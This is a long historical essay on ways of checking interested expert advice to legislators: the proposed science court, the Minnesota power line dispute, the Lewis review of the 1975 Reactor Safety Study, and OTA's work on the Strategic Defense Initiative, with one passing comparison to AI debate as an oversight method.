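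Allan Mazur, a sociologist with degrees in physics and engineering, had proposed much the same procedure in 1973 after comparing the disputes over nuclear power and fluoridation. Hans Bethe, one of the first witnesses at Gore's hearings, suggested that Mazur contact Kantrowitz. In 1975 Kantrowitz published a fuller version, in which advocates would cross-examine each other before a standing group of scientific judges. The Ford administration set up a task force the next year, with Kantrowitz as chairman and Mazur as a member. The two wrote most of its interim report, which *Science* printed in August 1976 without peer review.

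The journalist Daniel Greenberg had by then named the idea the "science court". Kantrowitz preferred "Institution for Scientific Judgment", and Mazur thought the word "court" caused trouble almost from the start. Still, about 250 people attended a meeting on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, who came as the plan's most celebrated critic, ended up endorsing an experiment to test it.

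### How the court would have worked

The task force wanted to test the procedure on a real dispute, with a grant from the National Science Foundation. One of the examples in Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, is saccharin, an artificial sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer. James Martin, a law professor at the University of Michigan, supported a trial of the court. A saccharin case would have gone roughly as follows:

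1. The organisers choose a policy question that depends on a disputed scientific claim, such as whether to ban saccharin.
2. They extract the factual part. The court considers whether saccharin causes cancer in people, to what degree and in what circumstances. It makes no recommendation about a ban.
3. Interested groups apply to argue each side, and the court picks an advocate for each, much as an agency picks a contractor. It also needs a panel of judges and a referee to keep order. The task force suggested a scientist with a legal adviser as referee, so that scientists would stay in charge.
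4. Each advocate submits a list of factual statements, and the other side accepts or challenges them one by one. The court takes the accepted statements as agreed.
5. At a public hearing, the advocates present their evidence on the remaining statements and cross-examine each other.
6. The judges publish a report. It lists the agreed statements, gives findings on the contested ones, and identifies questions on which the evidence is too weak for a finding. The judges may also suggest research that would help.

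Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, explains that the science court's report would have had no legal standing. It would have gone to whoever had to make the decision. Field (2000), in *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*, quotes the task force as saying, "We have no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". Its members hoped to give policymakers a technical basis they could defend when a decision was urgent.

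The judges were to be established scientists from fields adjacent to the disputed one. A toxicologist who had spent ten years on saccharin would understand the evidence best, but would probably have taken a side and might have a reputation or a grant at stake. A biochemist who had never worked on sweeteners could follow the argument and notice an evasion without having published opinions to defend. Richard Talbott, a critic of the proposal, saw a contradiction in this, because anyone competent to understand the dispute would already have firm views on it. That seems too strong, since scientists often follow work in neighbouring fields without taking sides.

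Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist of science, doubted that any judge would be free of predispositions. Her objection is harder to answer, because scientists in neighbouring fields may depend on the same agencies for money. Kantrowitz himself later complained that science had lost its independence as its demand for funding grew.

### The case for trying it

Martin began by arguing that a legislature sometimes has to decide by a deadline, while scientists can wait as long as they like for a correct answer. Courts produce reasonably reliable answers that are final for the dispute at hand, and Martin thought their use of cross-examination was most worth copying. He was tired of reading pairs of learned discussions that reached opposite conclusions and never answered each other. AI debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, rests on a similar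 idea.

In the missile defence dispute, the fourth step would have required Wohlstetter and Rathjens to accept or challenge in writing each other's assumptions about a Soviet attack before anyone testified. Senators could then have seen much sooner how far the two men's disagreement rested on guesses.

Mazur tried this step on a real controversy in New York State, where scientists were arguing about whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines were a health hazard. The leading spokesmen on each side had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never communicated directly about their disagreements. Mazur asked Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who believed the fields were hazardous, for a list of their factual claims and sent it to their opponents. The opponents replied that the claims were vague and untestable. Becker and Marino revised the list, and the other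 side generally thought the new version stated the facts in dispute much better.

The exchange showed that one side had misunderstood the other's position. Some disagreements disappeared when the scientists reworded a statement to make it more specific or less extreme. From this and a few university hearings, Mazur concluded that opposed experts disagree about fewer facts than they or anyone else thinks. Nobody could yet resolve any of the few disputes that remained, usually because the data did not exist.

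This led him to conclude, oddly for a founder of the science court, that it probably didn't need judges. If the only questions left are unanswerable, a panel can do little more than say so. A referee who helps the two sides write down what they agree and disagree about would be enough. Don Scroggin, a Washington lawyer, had proposed a very similar process, a conference that would end with a joint paper and no ruling.

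Mazur's finding is the most useful result of the effort, but the evidence for it is limited. He stopped the power line exchange before any hearing, and he was assessing a procedure he had helped to invent. The lists can also contain only what the two sides know and choose to put forward. Safeguard's critics could not have listed the Army's private doubts, because they had not seen them.

### Objections and replies

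Critics most often objected that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated. Nelkin, the physicist Barry Casper of Carleton College in Minnesota, and the political scientists Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams all made versions of this argument. Mazur called it a red herring. He granted that every human statement involves some evaluation, and wanted to remove only the blatant kind, which leads supporters and opponents of a policy to find different "facts". In practice, he found it easy to ask whether chemicals from Love Canal, a waste dump in New York State, had made nearby residents ill without asking what anyone should do for them.

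Mazur's reply shows that the answer to a neutrally worded question may still contain a policy choice. Martin explained that mathematical models often need a number for something nobody has measured, and choosing that number means deciding how to proceed in ignorance. To estimate the risk of a small dose of saccharin from experiments with large doses, for instance, a scientist has to assume how quickly the risk falls as the dose falls. A cautious assumption and a less cautious one could both be reasonable and lead to opposite findings. Martin did not think this ruled out a science court, but he wanted any such procedure to point out each assumption to the policymaker and explain how it affected the certainty of the answer. That would help legislators a good deal, provided the summary they read included the assumptions.

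Nelkin warned that readers would drop the judges' qualifications and treat the court's findings as more definitive than intended. Matheny and Williams thought people might confuse a fair hearing with an accurate one, which could give the result a "false validity" and discourage further research. Other critics compared the court to the Church's treatment of Galileo, or feared that scientists on the losing side would lose their funding.

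Supporters could answer that the ruling would not be binding, that the judges would publish it, and that they could decline to make a finding. Mazur came to suggest removing the judges, which would eliminate the objection but also much of what a legislature might want from the court. A member who cannot weigh the evidence benefits from a ruling mainly by trusting it, and the more people trust the court, the more damage a mistaken ruling can do.

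Critics of the adversarial procedure included lawyers. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor at Columbia, called such procedures "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding scientific truth because they put fairness and due process first. Nelkin added that they reward winning and are expensive. Field gives an example from federal rulemaking, in which a trial-type hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 percent peanuts lasted over ten years and filled more than 7,700 pages. Mazur, however, had argued in 1973 that polarisation might be useful, because a judge can compare two positions more easily when their supporters have pushed them to extremes. Martin thought a referee could prevent most courtroom abuses.

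In spring 1977, the federal energy agency tried a similar procedure to assess eleven unconventional designs for fusion reactors. According to *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a set of news reports in Physics Today from November 1978, each design had advocates, who had usually helped to develop it, and critics, who looked for its weaknesses. A panel of plasma physicists, reactor specialists and a utility representative then scored the design on its physics, its technology and its desirability as a reactor.

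James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, said the participants behaved much more like scientists than lawyers. Some critics changed their minds when the advocates produced convincing evidence. He thought others did not fully understand their role or take it seriously enough. This is a danger whenever critics are assigned, since a panel that hears a half-hearted critic may believe a design has passed a proper test. The case was also an easy one for the procedure, because there was no public fight over the designs and the agency could order its researchers to take part.

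Casper's main objection was that choosing which facts matter is itself a political judgment, and that a court confined to facts would leave out the considerations that made a dispute important. Garwin had made a similar complaint about the Operations Research Society's inquiry into missile defence. Kantrowitz replied that a science court could take up much broader issues, as long as it ruled only on their factual basis. This would let the court consider more questions, but someone would still have to choose them, as Casper soon saw in his own state, Minnesota.

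### The power line in Minnesota

In 1973 two electric cooperatives announced that they would build a coal-fired power station in North Dakota and a 400-kilovolt direct-current line to carry its electricity to Minnesota. About 170 miles of the line would cross western and central Minnesota, on towers about 180 feet high. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways, because it would be unsightly, and state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The cooperatives therefore proposed routes that ran diagonally across many farmers' fields.

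Some farmers feared that the line would harm people and livestock through ozone, charged particles in the air or electric shocks. Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* reports that they also complained that the towers would obstruct irrigation equipment, the wires would make aerial spraying dangerous, and the planners had overstated how much electricity Minnesota needed. The state had given them some reason to be suspicious about the need for the line. The chronology in Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota Powerline Construction Oral History Project* (1981) shows that officials approved a corridor in October 1975 but did not certify the need until April 1976.

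After Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976, his staff decided that the dispute was about compensation, legal procedure, and health and safety. They thought the courts and the legislature could deal with the first two. In March 1977, Perpich publicly proposed a science court to deal with health and safety, and officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to pay for it.

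The farmers and the cooperatives could not agree on what the science court would consider. The cooperatives and Governor Perpich wanted it to consider only health and safety. The farmers also wanted it to examine the need for the line, other possible routes, its effect on farming, and the cooperatives' power to take land by eminent domain. They wanted Perpich himself to be the judge, so that an elected official would have to answer for the decision, or at least could not shift responsibility to a panel of scientists.

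Meanwhile, the state supreme court ruled in the cooperatives' favour on September 30, 1977, and construction in Minnesota began on November 1. On December 15 opponents of the line agreed to demand a science court, but five days later they decided to support one only if construction stopped while it sat. In January Perpich authorised sending up to 175 state troopers to Pope County, where protesters were obstructing the work. That spring he rejected both the wider scope and the suggestion that he act as judge, and the science court never sat.

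Ed Schrom, a farmer and state senator who thought the line should go ahead, told an interviewer in February 1978 that he doubted the opponents still believed in the health hazards, because they would not accept a science court. Laypeople often make this sort of inference about experts and advocates, but it is weak here. Opponents who sincerely feared the line had good reason to want construction stopped first, since a finding against it would help them much less once the towers were up.

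Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone, who interviewed farmers in the protest, reported that health had never been the farmers' main grievance. They said the protest had turned to health because of environmental impact statements and similar procedures, and because an uncertain threat to health helped to recruit supporters. The farmers were angriest about losing their land without their consent, for a public need they did not believe in. The proposed court would have dealt with "only quite peripheral technical issues".

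Casper sided with the protesters. He ran for lieutenant governor in 1978 alongside Alice Tripp, a protest leader, and they took 20 percent of the primary vote against Perpich and his running mate. But he and Wellstone admitted that the health argument was partly tactical, and their account is easier to believe because this admission worked against their own side.

Kantrowitz thought Governor Perpich had lacked the power to make people take part. Other supporters said the dispute was too far advanced by the time anyone proposed a court. Both explanations are plausible, but neither addresses the court's scope. With more power, Perpich could have obtained a ruling on ozone, but the farmers would have been just as angry.

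Perpich's version of the court left out the cooperatives' claims on which the farmers most wanted an independent opinion. A broader court could have examined those claims within Kantrowitz's rules. Whether farmers should give up land for the public good is a question of values, but the forecast of electricity demand was a factual claim, and it came from cooperatives that wanted to build. Their cost estimates should also have been examined. GAO's *Coal Creek* (1979) found that the estimated cost of the whole project had risen from $537 million in 1973 to over $1.2 billion.

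The line went into commercial service in August 1979. Vandals toppled sixteen of its towers between 1978 and 1983. Robert Banks, who had written the state health department's study of the line, concluded that a science court could help with narrow regulatory questions on which scientists disagreed. He thought it was no longer an effective way to resolve a controversy that had reached the public. If he is right, a legislature would have to convene the court before most of its members had any reason to care about the subject.

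The prospect of a science court may have had some effect in medicine. In early 1977 the editor of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* proposed using the procedure to settle guidelines for routine breast x-rays. He reported that this prospect was enough to make the relevant medical societies agree on guidelines themselves. This is his own account, and the societies might have agreed anyway.

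### Later attempts

In 1976 both presidential candidates endorsed the principle of a science court, and leaders of the main scientific societies supported a trial, but Jimmy Carter's new administration let the plan drop. Mazur thought the administration had other priorities. Kantrowitz, more bitterly, wrote that elected officials had no interest in something that would limit their freedom "to state the scientific facts as they wanted them stated". He had proposed the court and was disappointed by the outcome, but Foster's testimony on the O'Neill panel lends his view some support.

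By 1979 Martin had come to think that a national court suited only a few very large questions. He suggested that existing agencies adopt parts of the procedure, especially cross-examination and the labelling of uncertainty. Kantrowitz later ran small hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth, more like college seminars than trials, on the health effects of Love Canal and on whether the "Star Wars" missile defence could work. Mazur noticed that in every case the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be urged. An adviser who has a stake in the outcome and whom the government already listens to has little to gain from a fair hearing, so a legislature that relied on volunteers would tend to lose the witnesses it most needed to question.

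Several later efforts dealt with climate change. The Federation of American Scientists organised a proceeding on global warming for the World Bank. In 2017 Scott Pruitt, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, proposed that a "red team" of critics should attack mainstream climate science while a "blue team" defended it, but the exercise never took place.

In 2025 the Energy Department published a report by five researchers known for doubting mainstream conclusions about the dangers of climate change. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen them himself. In effect, the department had appointed a red team without a blue team or a judge. More than 85 scientists responded with a long rebuttal, and environmental groups sued. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory committees to have a balanced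 membership and hold public meetings.

There is very little direct evidence on whether a science court would work. Jurs describes no full-scale test of the task force's procedure, and the smaller trials did not compare judges' rulings with what scientists later discovered. Sevier (2014) complains in *Redesigning the Science Court* that proposals for such courts offer plenty of theory but little empirical support. His own experiments tested a redesigned court for lawsuits. People liked it more than the alternatives and believed it to be more accurate and legitimate, but those ratings do not show whether its rulings would be correct.

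## The review of the 1975 reactor safety study

Nuclear power was one of the disputes that led Mazur to propose a science court. No such court ever heard it, but in 1977 a House committee chairman obtained an independent review as a check on the government's main claim about reactor safety. In an independent review, experts who neither wrote a study nor answer to its sponsor examine the finished work. Unlike a science court, this doesn't require advocates.

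The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) is also known as WASH-1400, or the Rasmussen report, after its director, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started the study in 1972. It took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Only about ten of those people were AEC employees, but the team did most of its work at AEC headquarters, and an AEC official, Saul Levine, ran the project from day to day.

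The AEC had a stake in the study's findings. In August 1972 its chairman told Congress that the study would provide a basis for recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits how much companies must pay after a nuclear accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recorded this purpose in its 1979 policy statement on the study. The NRC had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, including the unfinished study, in January 1975.

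### From component failures to a meltdown

No American commercial power reactor had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel melts and may release large amounts of radioactivity, so Rasmussen's team had to calculate the probability of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, wondered at the outset whether they dared attempt it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

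The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches of the event tree.

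Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, meaning years of operation by one reactor. Two emergency pumps stand ready, either of which can keep the fuel cool, and each fails once in 100 attempts. These figures are invented. If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both fail is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

Multiplying by the probability of a broken pipe gives one core melt in 10 million reactor-years.

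Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire that burns through both power cables. The probability of a shared failure is 0.001, and each pump fails separately with a probability of about 0.009. The probability that both fail is now:

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

That gives a core melt about once in 925,000 reactor-years, eleven times as often as in the first calculation. Each pump still fails once in 100 attempts, so an engineer with only the pumps' separate test records could not tell which calculation was right. Adding a third pump would make the first estimate 100 times smaller but would hardly change the second if the fire could disable all three.

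In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had placed the systems' cables too close together. The operators improvised and shut the reactor down safely.

### The summary's reassuring comparisons

The study estimated the probability of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the AEC expected by about 1980. It gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. Most core melts would kill nobody in the short term. The executive summary put the probability of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million per year for all 100 reactors, and pointed out that a meteor was equally likely to kill that many in an American population centre. It also compared the risks to an individual:

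| Cause of death | Chance per person per year |
| --- | --- |
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 |

The summary said that society at large should judge whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC's less restrained press release called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" and repeated several of the comparisons.

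### Udall's request and the choice of reviewers

Critics objected to the draft in 1974 and continued to object after the study was published. The fullest criticism was *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigned on reactor safety. Morris Udall of Arizona, who chaired the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs, held a hearing on the study in June 1976. He later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the public television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he held it because many scientists were unhappy with the study and its supporters were using it to help pass the Price-Anderson legislation.

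In March 1977, after his subcommittee's staff had published its own observations on the study, Udall asked the NRC to convene a group that included critics to write a new summary. He thought the existing one misled readers about how certain and comprehensive the conclusions were. The NRC refused, saying that the summary expressed its authors' views and that a second one would not change them. It instead offered a review of the critics' comments and the study's method. Udall disagreed but accepted the offer, and asked that the review concentrate on what the study "does and does not tell us about reactor safety".

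The review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), contains the correspondence and describes how the NRC chose the group's seven members. The selection was not fully independent. Levine, who had run the study and by then headed the NRC's research office, approached Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The two men redrafted the group's charter and drew up the list of members. One member, Herbert Kouts, had directed reactor safety research at the AEC while the study was under way. Another, Robert Budnitz, accepted a job as Levine's deputy before the group had finished, and Lewis kept him on.

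The group also reported to the NRC, which had published the study, so it did not fully meet the definition of an independent review. Its report was still severe, probably in part because Lewis and Levine had included known critics, such as the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, as well as people who had praised the study. Von Hippel could put his disagreements in footnotes, and did. Lewis also wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the group. Udall was waiting for the result, which must have made a whitewash less attractive.

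### What the review found

After a year of meetings and testimony, Lewis and colleagues endorsed event trees and fault trees and urged the NRC to use them more. They considered the study a large advance on earlier attempts. But they were certain that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and that its margin of a factor of five was too small.

The group was particularly annoyed by how the study calculated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail in a boiling water reactor. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in 100 affected every rod, all three would fail once in a million times. The study took the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product, and got one in a billion. The group wrote that the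 arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher.

The effect on the study's overall answer was much smaller than a factor of 500. NRC staff later used operating experience to estimate how often a reactor's whole emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. Their estimate was four to five times higher than the study's. That is a large gap for a study that claimed to be accurate within a factor of five, though this failure rate was only one of its many inputs.

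Lewis and colleagues would not say whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions and could not weigh them against each other. The study had probably underestimated common causes of failure, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes mattered as little as it concluded. But it also gave operators too little credit for improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry, and many of its uncertain figures reflected regulators' habitual caution. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, was more confident. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four. EPRI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the head of its safety department had signed the Lewis report.

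The group also criticised how the study's staff handled outside comments. The staff had circulated a draft, as the Office of Technology Assessment did with its own studies, but decided for themselves which objections to accept. One company told the group that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft remained in the final version. Reviewers struggled to follow any calculation through the report, which was nearly a foot thick and had no index.

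Lewis and colleagues criticized the executive summary most strongly. They called it "a poor description of the contents of the report" and found its tone soothing. It did not convey the full consequences of an accident or put enough emphasis on the uncertainty. This was arguably a more serious failing than the control rod calculation, since few policymakers would read the rest of the report.

### Was the study biased?

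Daniel Ford, director of the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the group that the study's team had dishonestly avoided evidence about poor quality control in reactors, a more serious charge than bias. He relied on memos in which a team member recommended examining the deficiencies that inspectors had found, rather than looking only for evidence that quality control was adequate.

Lewis and colleagues rejected the charge of dishonesty, but they strongly disapproved that the team had considered the first approach at all. Von Hippel dissociated himself from this part of their report. The final study left out a long section on quality control, and the memo writer told the group that omitting it was right because opponents could have misused its facts. Leaving out accurate information because of what readers might conclude from it is a form of bias, even if nobody lies.

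A better test of bias is whether the errors mostly favor the same conclusion. The errors in the calculations did not. One procedure that the review group called "plain wrong" had made reactors look more dangerous. The faults in the summary, however, mostly made reactors look safer. This suggests that the engineers had attempted something too difficult, and that whoever presented their results wanted to reassure people.

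Overstated certainty is therefore a warning sign of bias, but not proof of it. An adviser with a stake in the outcome can mislead an overseer without changing the main estimate, by making the range around it too narrow. Honest experts also make the range too narrow when they consult too few people who disagree with them. Lewis and colleagues gave this explanation for the study's narrow range on the health effects of radiation.

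In January 1979 the NRC accepted the group's findings. It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of the method. Both sides claimed support from the review. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists said the review had essentially demolished the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe. John Taylor of the reactor builder Westinghouse replied that the reactors' safety rested on engineering standards older than the study. Lewis said reactors were not necessarily less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not as clear about the safety of nuclear power as we were".

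### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, about two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve then stuck open and let more water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

The accident did not by itself refute the study. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then. At the study's main estimate of 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 2 percent. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's stated range, it was about 10 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for the rate, based only on one core melt in 400 reactor-years, runs from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 70. The study's main estimate falls just outside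 this interval, but the top of its range falls well inside.

Even this probably makes the evidence against the study look too strong, because the count stops on the day of the accident. By 2020 American reactors had run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. But the industry changed its equipment and training after 1979, so the later record isn't a test of the reactors that Rasmussen's team studied. The accident also may not count as a core melt in the study's sense, because Rasmussen's team expected a melted core to breach its containment eventually, and this one did not.

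The accident is more informative about which failures matter. The study had concluded that unplanned shutdowns, small coolant leaks and human error contributed heavily to the risk, and all three occurred at Three Mile Island. The NRC had publicised the study's least reliable number but made too little use of this conclusion, which was one of the study's better findings. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect it.

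### What a committee could have checked

Senators had exposed Foster's account of the O'Neill report by reading the report itself. Udall's staff had a much longer document to check, but some of its claims could be tested with simple arithmetic. According to the study, radioactive strontium seeping from a melted core into a river with a flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second would remain well below the legal limit. By the study's own figures, more than 100 curies would leak each day, and a river of that size carries about 32 billion litres a day. That works out to about 3 billionths of a curie per litre, ten times the limit according to Lewis and colleagues.

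A reader could tell from the summary alone that its charts of deaths left out most of the harm. The charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident, as a footnote explained. At a probability of 1 in a million per reactor per year, the summary's figures imply fewer than ten such deaths. A table several pages later gives 170 cancers a year at the same probability, continuing at a declining rate for decades, though these would be hard to detect among the 17,000 that the same population would normally develop each year. Several reviewers had asked the staff to label the charts "early fatalities", but the staff had not done so.

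Members could also have asked where the factor of five came from, without having to calculate a better one. They could have asked how many reactors the team had examined in detail. The team had examined two and applied the results to 100, without estimating how much uncertainty this added. Members could also have asked which probabilities the team had measured and which it had taken from engineers' judgment, because the team often failed to state this in the study. A committee could have put these questions to Rasmussen in the autumn of 1975, before Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act that December.

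## The Office of Technology Assessment and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Morris Udall, who obtained the reactor review, also chaired the board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1979 and 1984. Unlike Lewis's group, which the NRC had convened to review a single study, OTA was a standing office that wrote its own studies, and Congress designed it so that members of both parties would trust them. That design came under the most strain over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that grew out of a speech by President Ronald Reagan in March 1983 and soon became known as "Star Wars".

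Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, traces OTA to two concerns. Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee from 1963, wanted early warning of the harm that new technologies might do, especially to the environment. Many of his colleagues mainly wanted technical advice that did not come from the executive branch. Jerome Wiesner, then President Kennedy's science adviser and later a leading critic of Safeguard, told the subcommittee that the executive's technical work had outgrown Congress's ability to deal with it. Kunkle thinks the desire for independent advice did more to get OTA created.

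The first concern also drew opposition. Some business leaders feared that an assessment office would become a regulator, and critics called the idea "technology arrestment". Some members of Congress worried about losing power to a new body. The bill's sponsors replied that OTA would only supply information, and during the House debate in 1972 the bill's manager promised that the office would make no policy for Congress. OTA's habit of offering options instead of recommendations therefore began partly as a concession to get the bill passed.

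The law put OTA under a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. If everyone voted, neither party could win without help from the other. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. An advisory council consisted of ten people from outside government and the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The director served for up to six years and sat on the board without a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, OTA could demand information from executive agencies, and its board could issue subpoenas. By 1984 OTA had about 145 permanent staff, around 100 of them scientists, engineers, physicians and lawyers.

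### Early trouble and the strategy of neutrality

Despite its evenly split board, OTA was not trusted at first. Board members had their own aides working inside the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). In 1977 a *New York Times* columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking OTA over, and Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, resigned from the board with the same complaint. Critics on the left called OTA a rubber stamp for the White House. Daddario, OTA's first director, also resigned that year, though he wrote in a letter quoted in OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1977* that he had always planned to leave after the first phase.

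The board then stopped involving itself in hiring and in choosing advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep OTA out of partisan fights and seems to have succeeded. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes a 1991 project by two Washington think tanks, one conservative and one more liberal, which found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The project attributed this largely to "its efforts to avoid taking firm stands on policy issues".

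*The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, by the political scientist Bruce Bimber, gives the fullest explanation of this behaviour. Bimber argues that whether experts become partisan when they work close to politicians depends on the institution they serve. A president's advisers answer to one person and gain influence by being loyal, but OTA answered to many committees and to both parties, so a study that pleased one group could lose it the support of another. Its staff had political opinions, but it was safer to keep them out of the reports. On his account, OTA stayed neutral to survive, and would do so as long as it had these incentives.

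Bimber's theory implies that an office that survives by not offending either party has little reason to slant its work towards one of them, but does have a reason to be vague when the evidence clearly favours one side. OTA was in that sense an interested adviser too, and missile defence was a good test of whether it would still state an unwelcome technical conclusion.

### From request to release

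In 1984 the House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked OTA for a full assessment of missile defence. Only a committee chairman, OTA's board or its director could request an assessment, and most requests came jointly from a chairman and the senior member of the other party, according to Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*. This made it harder for one legislator to commission a study just to support their own position.

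OTA's staff then worked out what the study should cover, who had a stake in it and who might sit on its panel. A badly framed question can determine the answer in advance, as critics of the science court had complained. OTA chose to ask why the country might want missile defences as well as whether they would work. The board approved the study on March 22, 1984.

The advisory panel came next, with 21 members for this study. They included Richard Garwin and Sidney Drell, both prominent in the fight over Safeguard, and Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary. Other members were executives from Lockheed, Martin Marietta and Rockwell, and senior people from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories. A panel normally met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Members with opposing views could each point out what the staff had taken for granted. OTA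 did not ask members to agree, so none could demand softer wording in exchange for signing. It also printed a notice that serving on the panel did not imply endorsement.

Outside contractors supplied specialised analysis, but OTA's staff wrote the report, which limited the influence of any one contractor. In December 1984 OTA held a workshop on Soviet military doctrine. Without it, engineers might have guessed how the Soviet Union would respond to an American defence. Much of the argument between Wohlstetter and Rathjens had depended on such guesses.

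As many as 100 outsiders, including the agencies and companies concerned, might review an OTA draft. The project staff decided which criticisms to accept, as the Reactor Safety Study's staff had. But OTA's staff also had to list the major criticisms and their replies in a memo, which went to the director and then to the board. The board had to authorise the report's release, so neither political party could easily claim that the other had ambushed it.

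In practice the board's control was looser than it sounds. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) reported that board meetings averaged less than an hour and usually approved the director's proposals by acclamation, aides having settled any disagreements beforehand. Warner also quoted a Senate aide who said that OTA's staff lobbied legislators to request studies, so a committee's request might have started as OTA's own idea.

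### Ashton Carter's paper

OTA skipped most of these steps for its first major publication on SDI. In 1983 it hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at MIT and former OTA employee who later became defence secretary, to study missile defence in space. That November, when he was about halfway through, Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish the result before a hearing in April. OTA issued it as a background paper, a category that didn't require an advisory panel or board approval.

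Reagan had called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) began by asking what that would mean literally. Five megatons of nuclear explosives on the ten largest American cities could kill several million people. He generously counted a defence as near-perfect if it let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the Soviet arsenal.

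The new idea in SDI was to destroy missiles in the boost phase, the few minutes when their engines are burning. A rising missile is hot and easy to see, and destroying it also destroys all the warheads it carries, as many as ten. Lasers or particle beams in space might strike quickly enough. But a missile like the American MX burned for about three minutes, and studies for the Defense Department had shown that a missile of similar size could burn out in under one minute if it carried a quarter less payload. The faster missile would also burn out inside the atmosphere, which some kinds of beam cannot penetrate.

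Any missiles that escaped would face other layers of defence. Carter used an example to show why protecting cities is much harder than protecting missile silos. Suppose the Soviet Union aims one warhead at each of ten silos, and the United States needs to save only one. If interceptors never miss, one is enough, because the defender can protect a single silo chosen at random. If the attacker doubles its force to 20 warheads, two for each silo, the defender needs one more interceptor.

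Now replace the silos with ten cities, all of which the defender wants to save. The attacker can send all ten warheads to any one of them. Short-range interceptors cannot help a distant city, so every city needs ten of its own:

10 cities × 10 interceptors = 100 interceptors

Doubling the attack with the same ten extra warheads now forces the defender to buy another 100, at 100 times the previous cost, with the same technology. Carter noted that the attacker would not have this advantage against weapons in orbit, which are not tied to one city. For those, his argument relied on countermeasures, such as faster missiles and attacks on the satellites. He wrote that somebody had already identified a countermeasure to every proposed defence. The Soviet Union could generally carry out these countermeasures with existing technology, while the defence depended on devices that nobody had yet built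 even in a laboratory.

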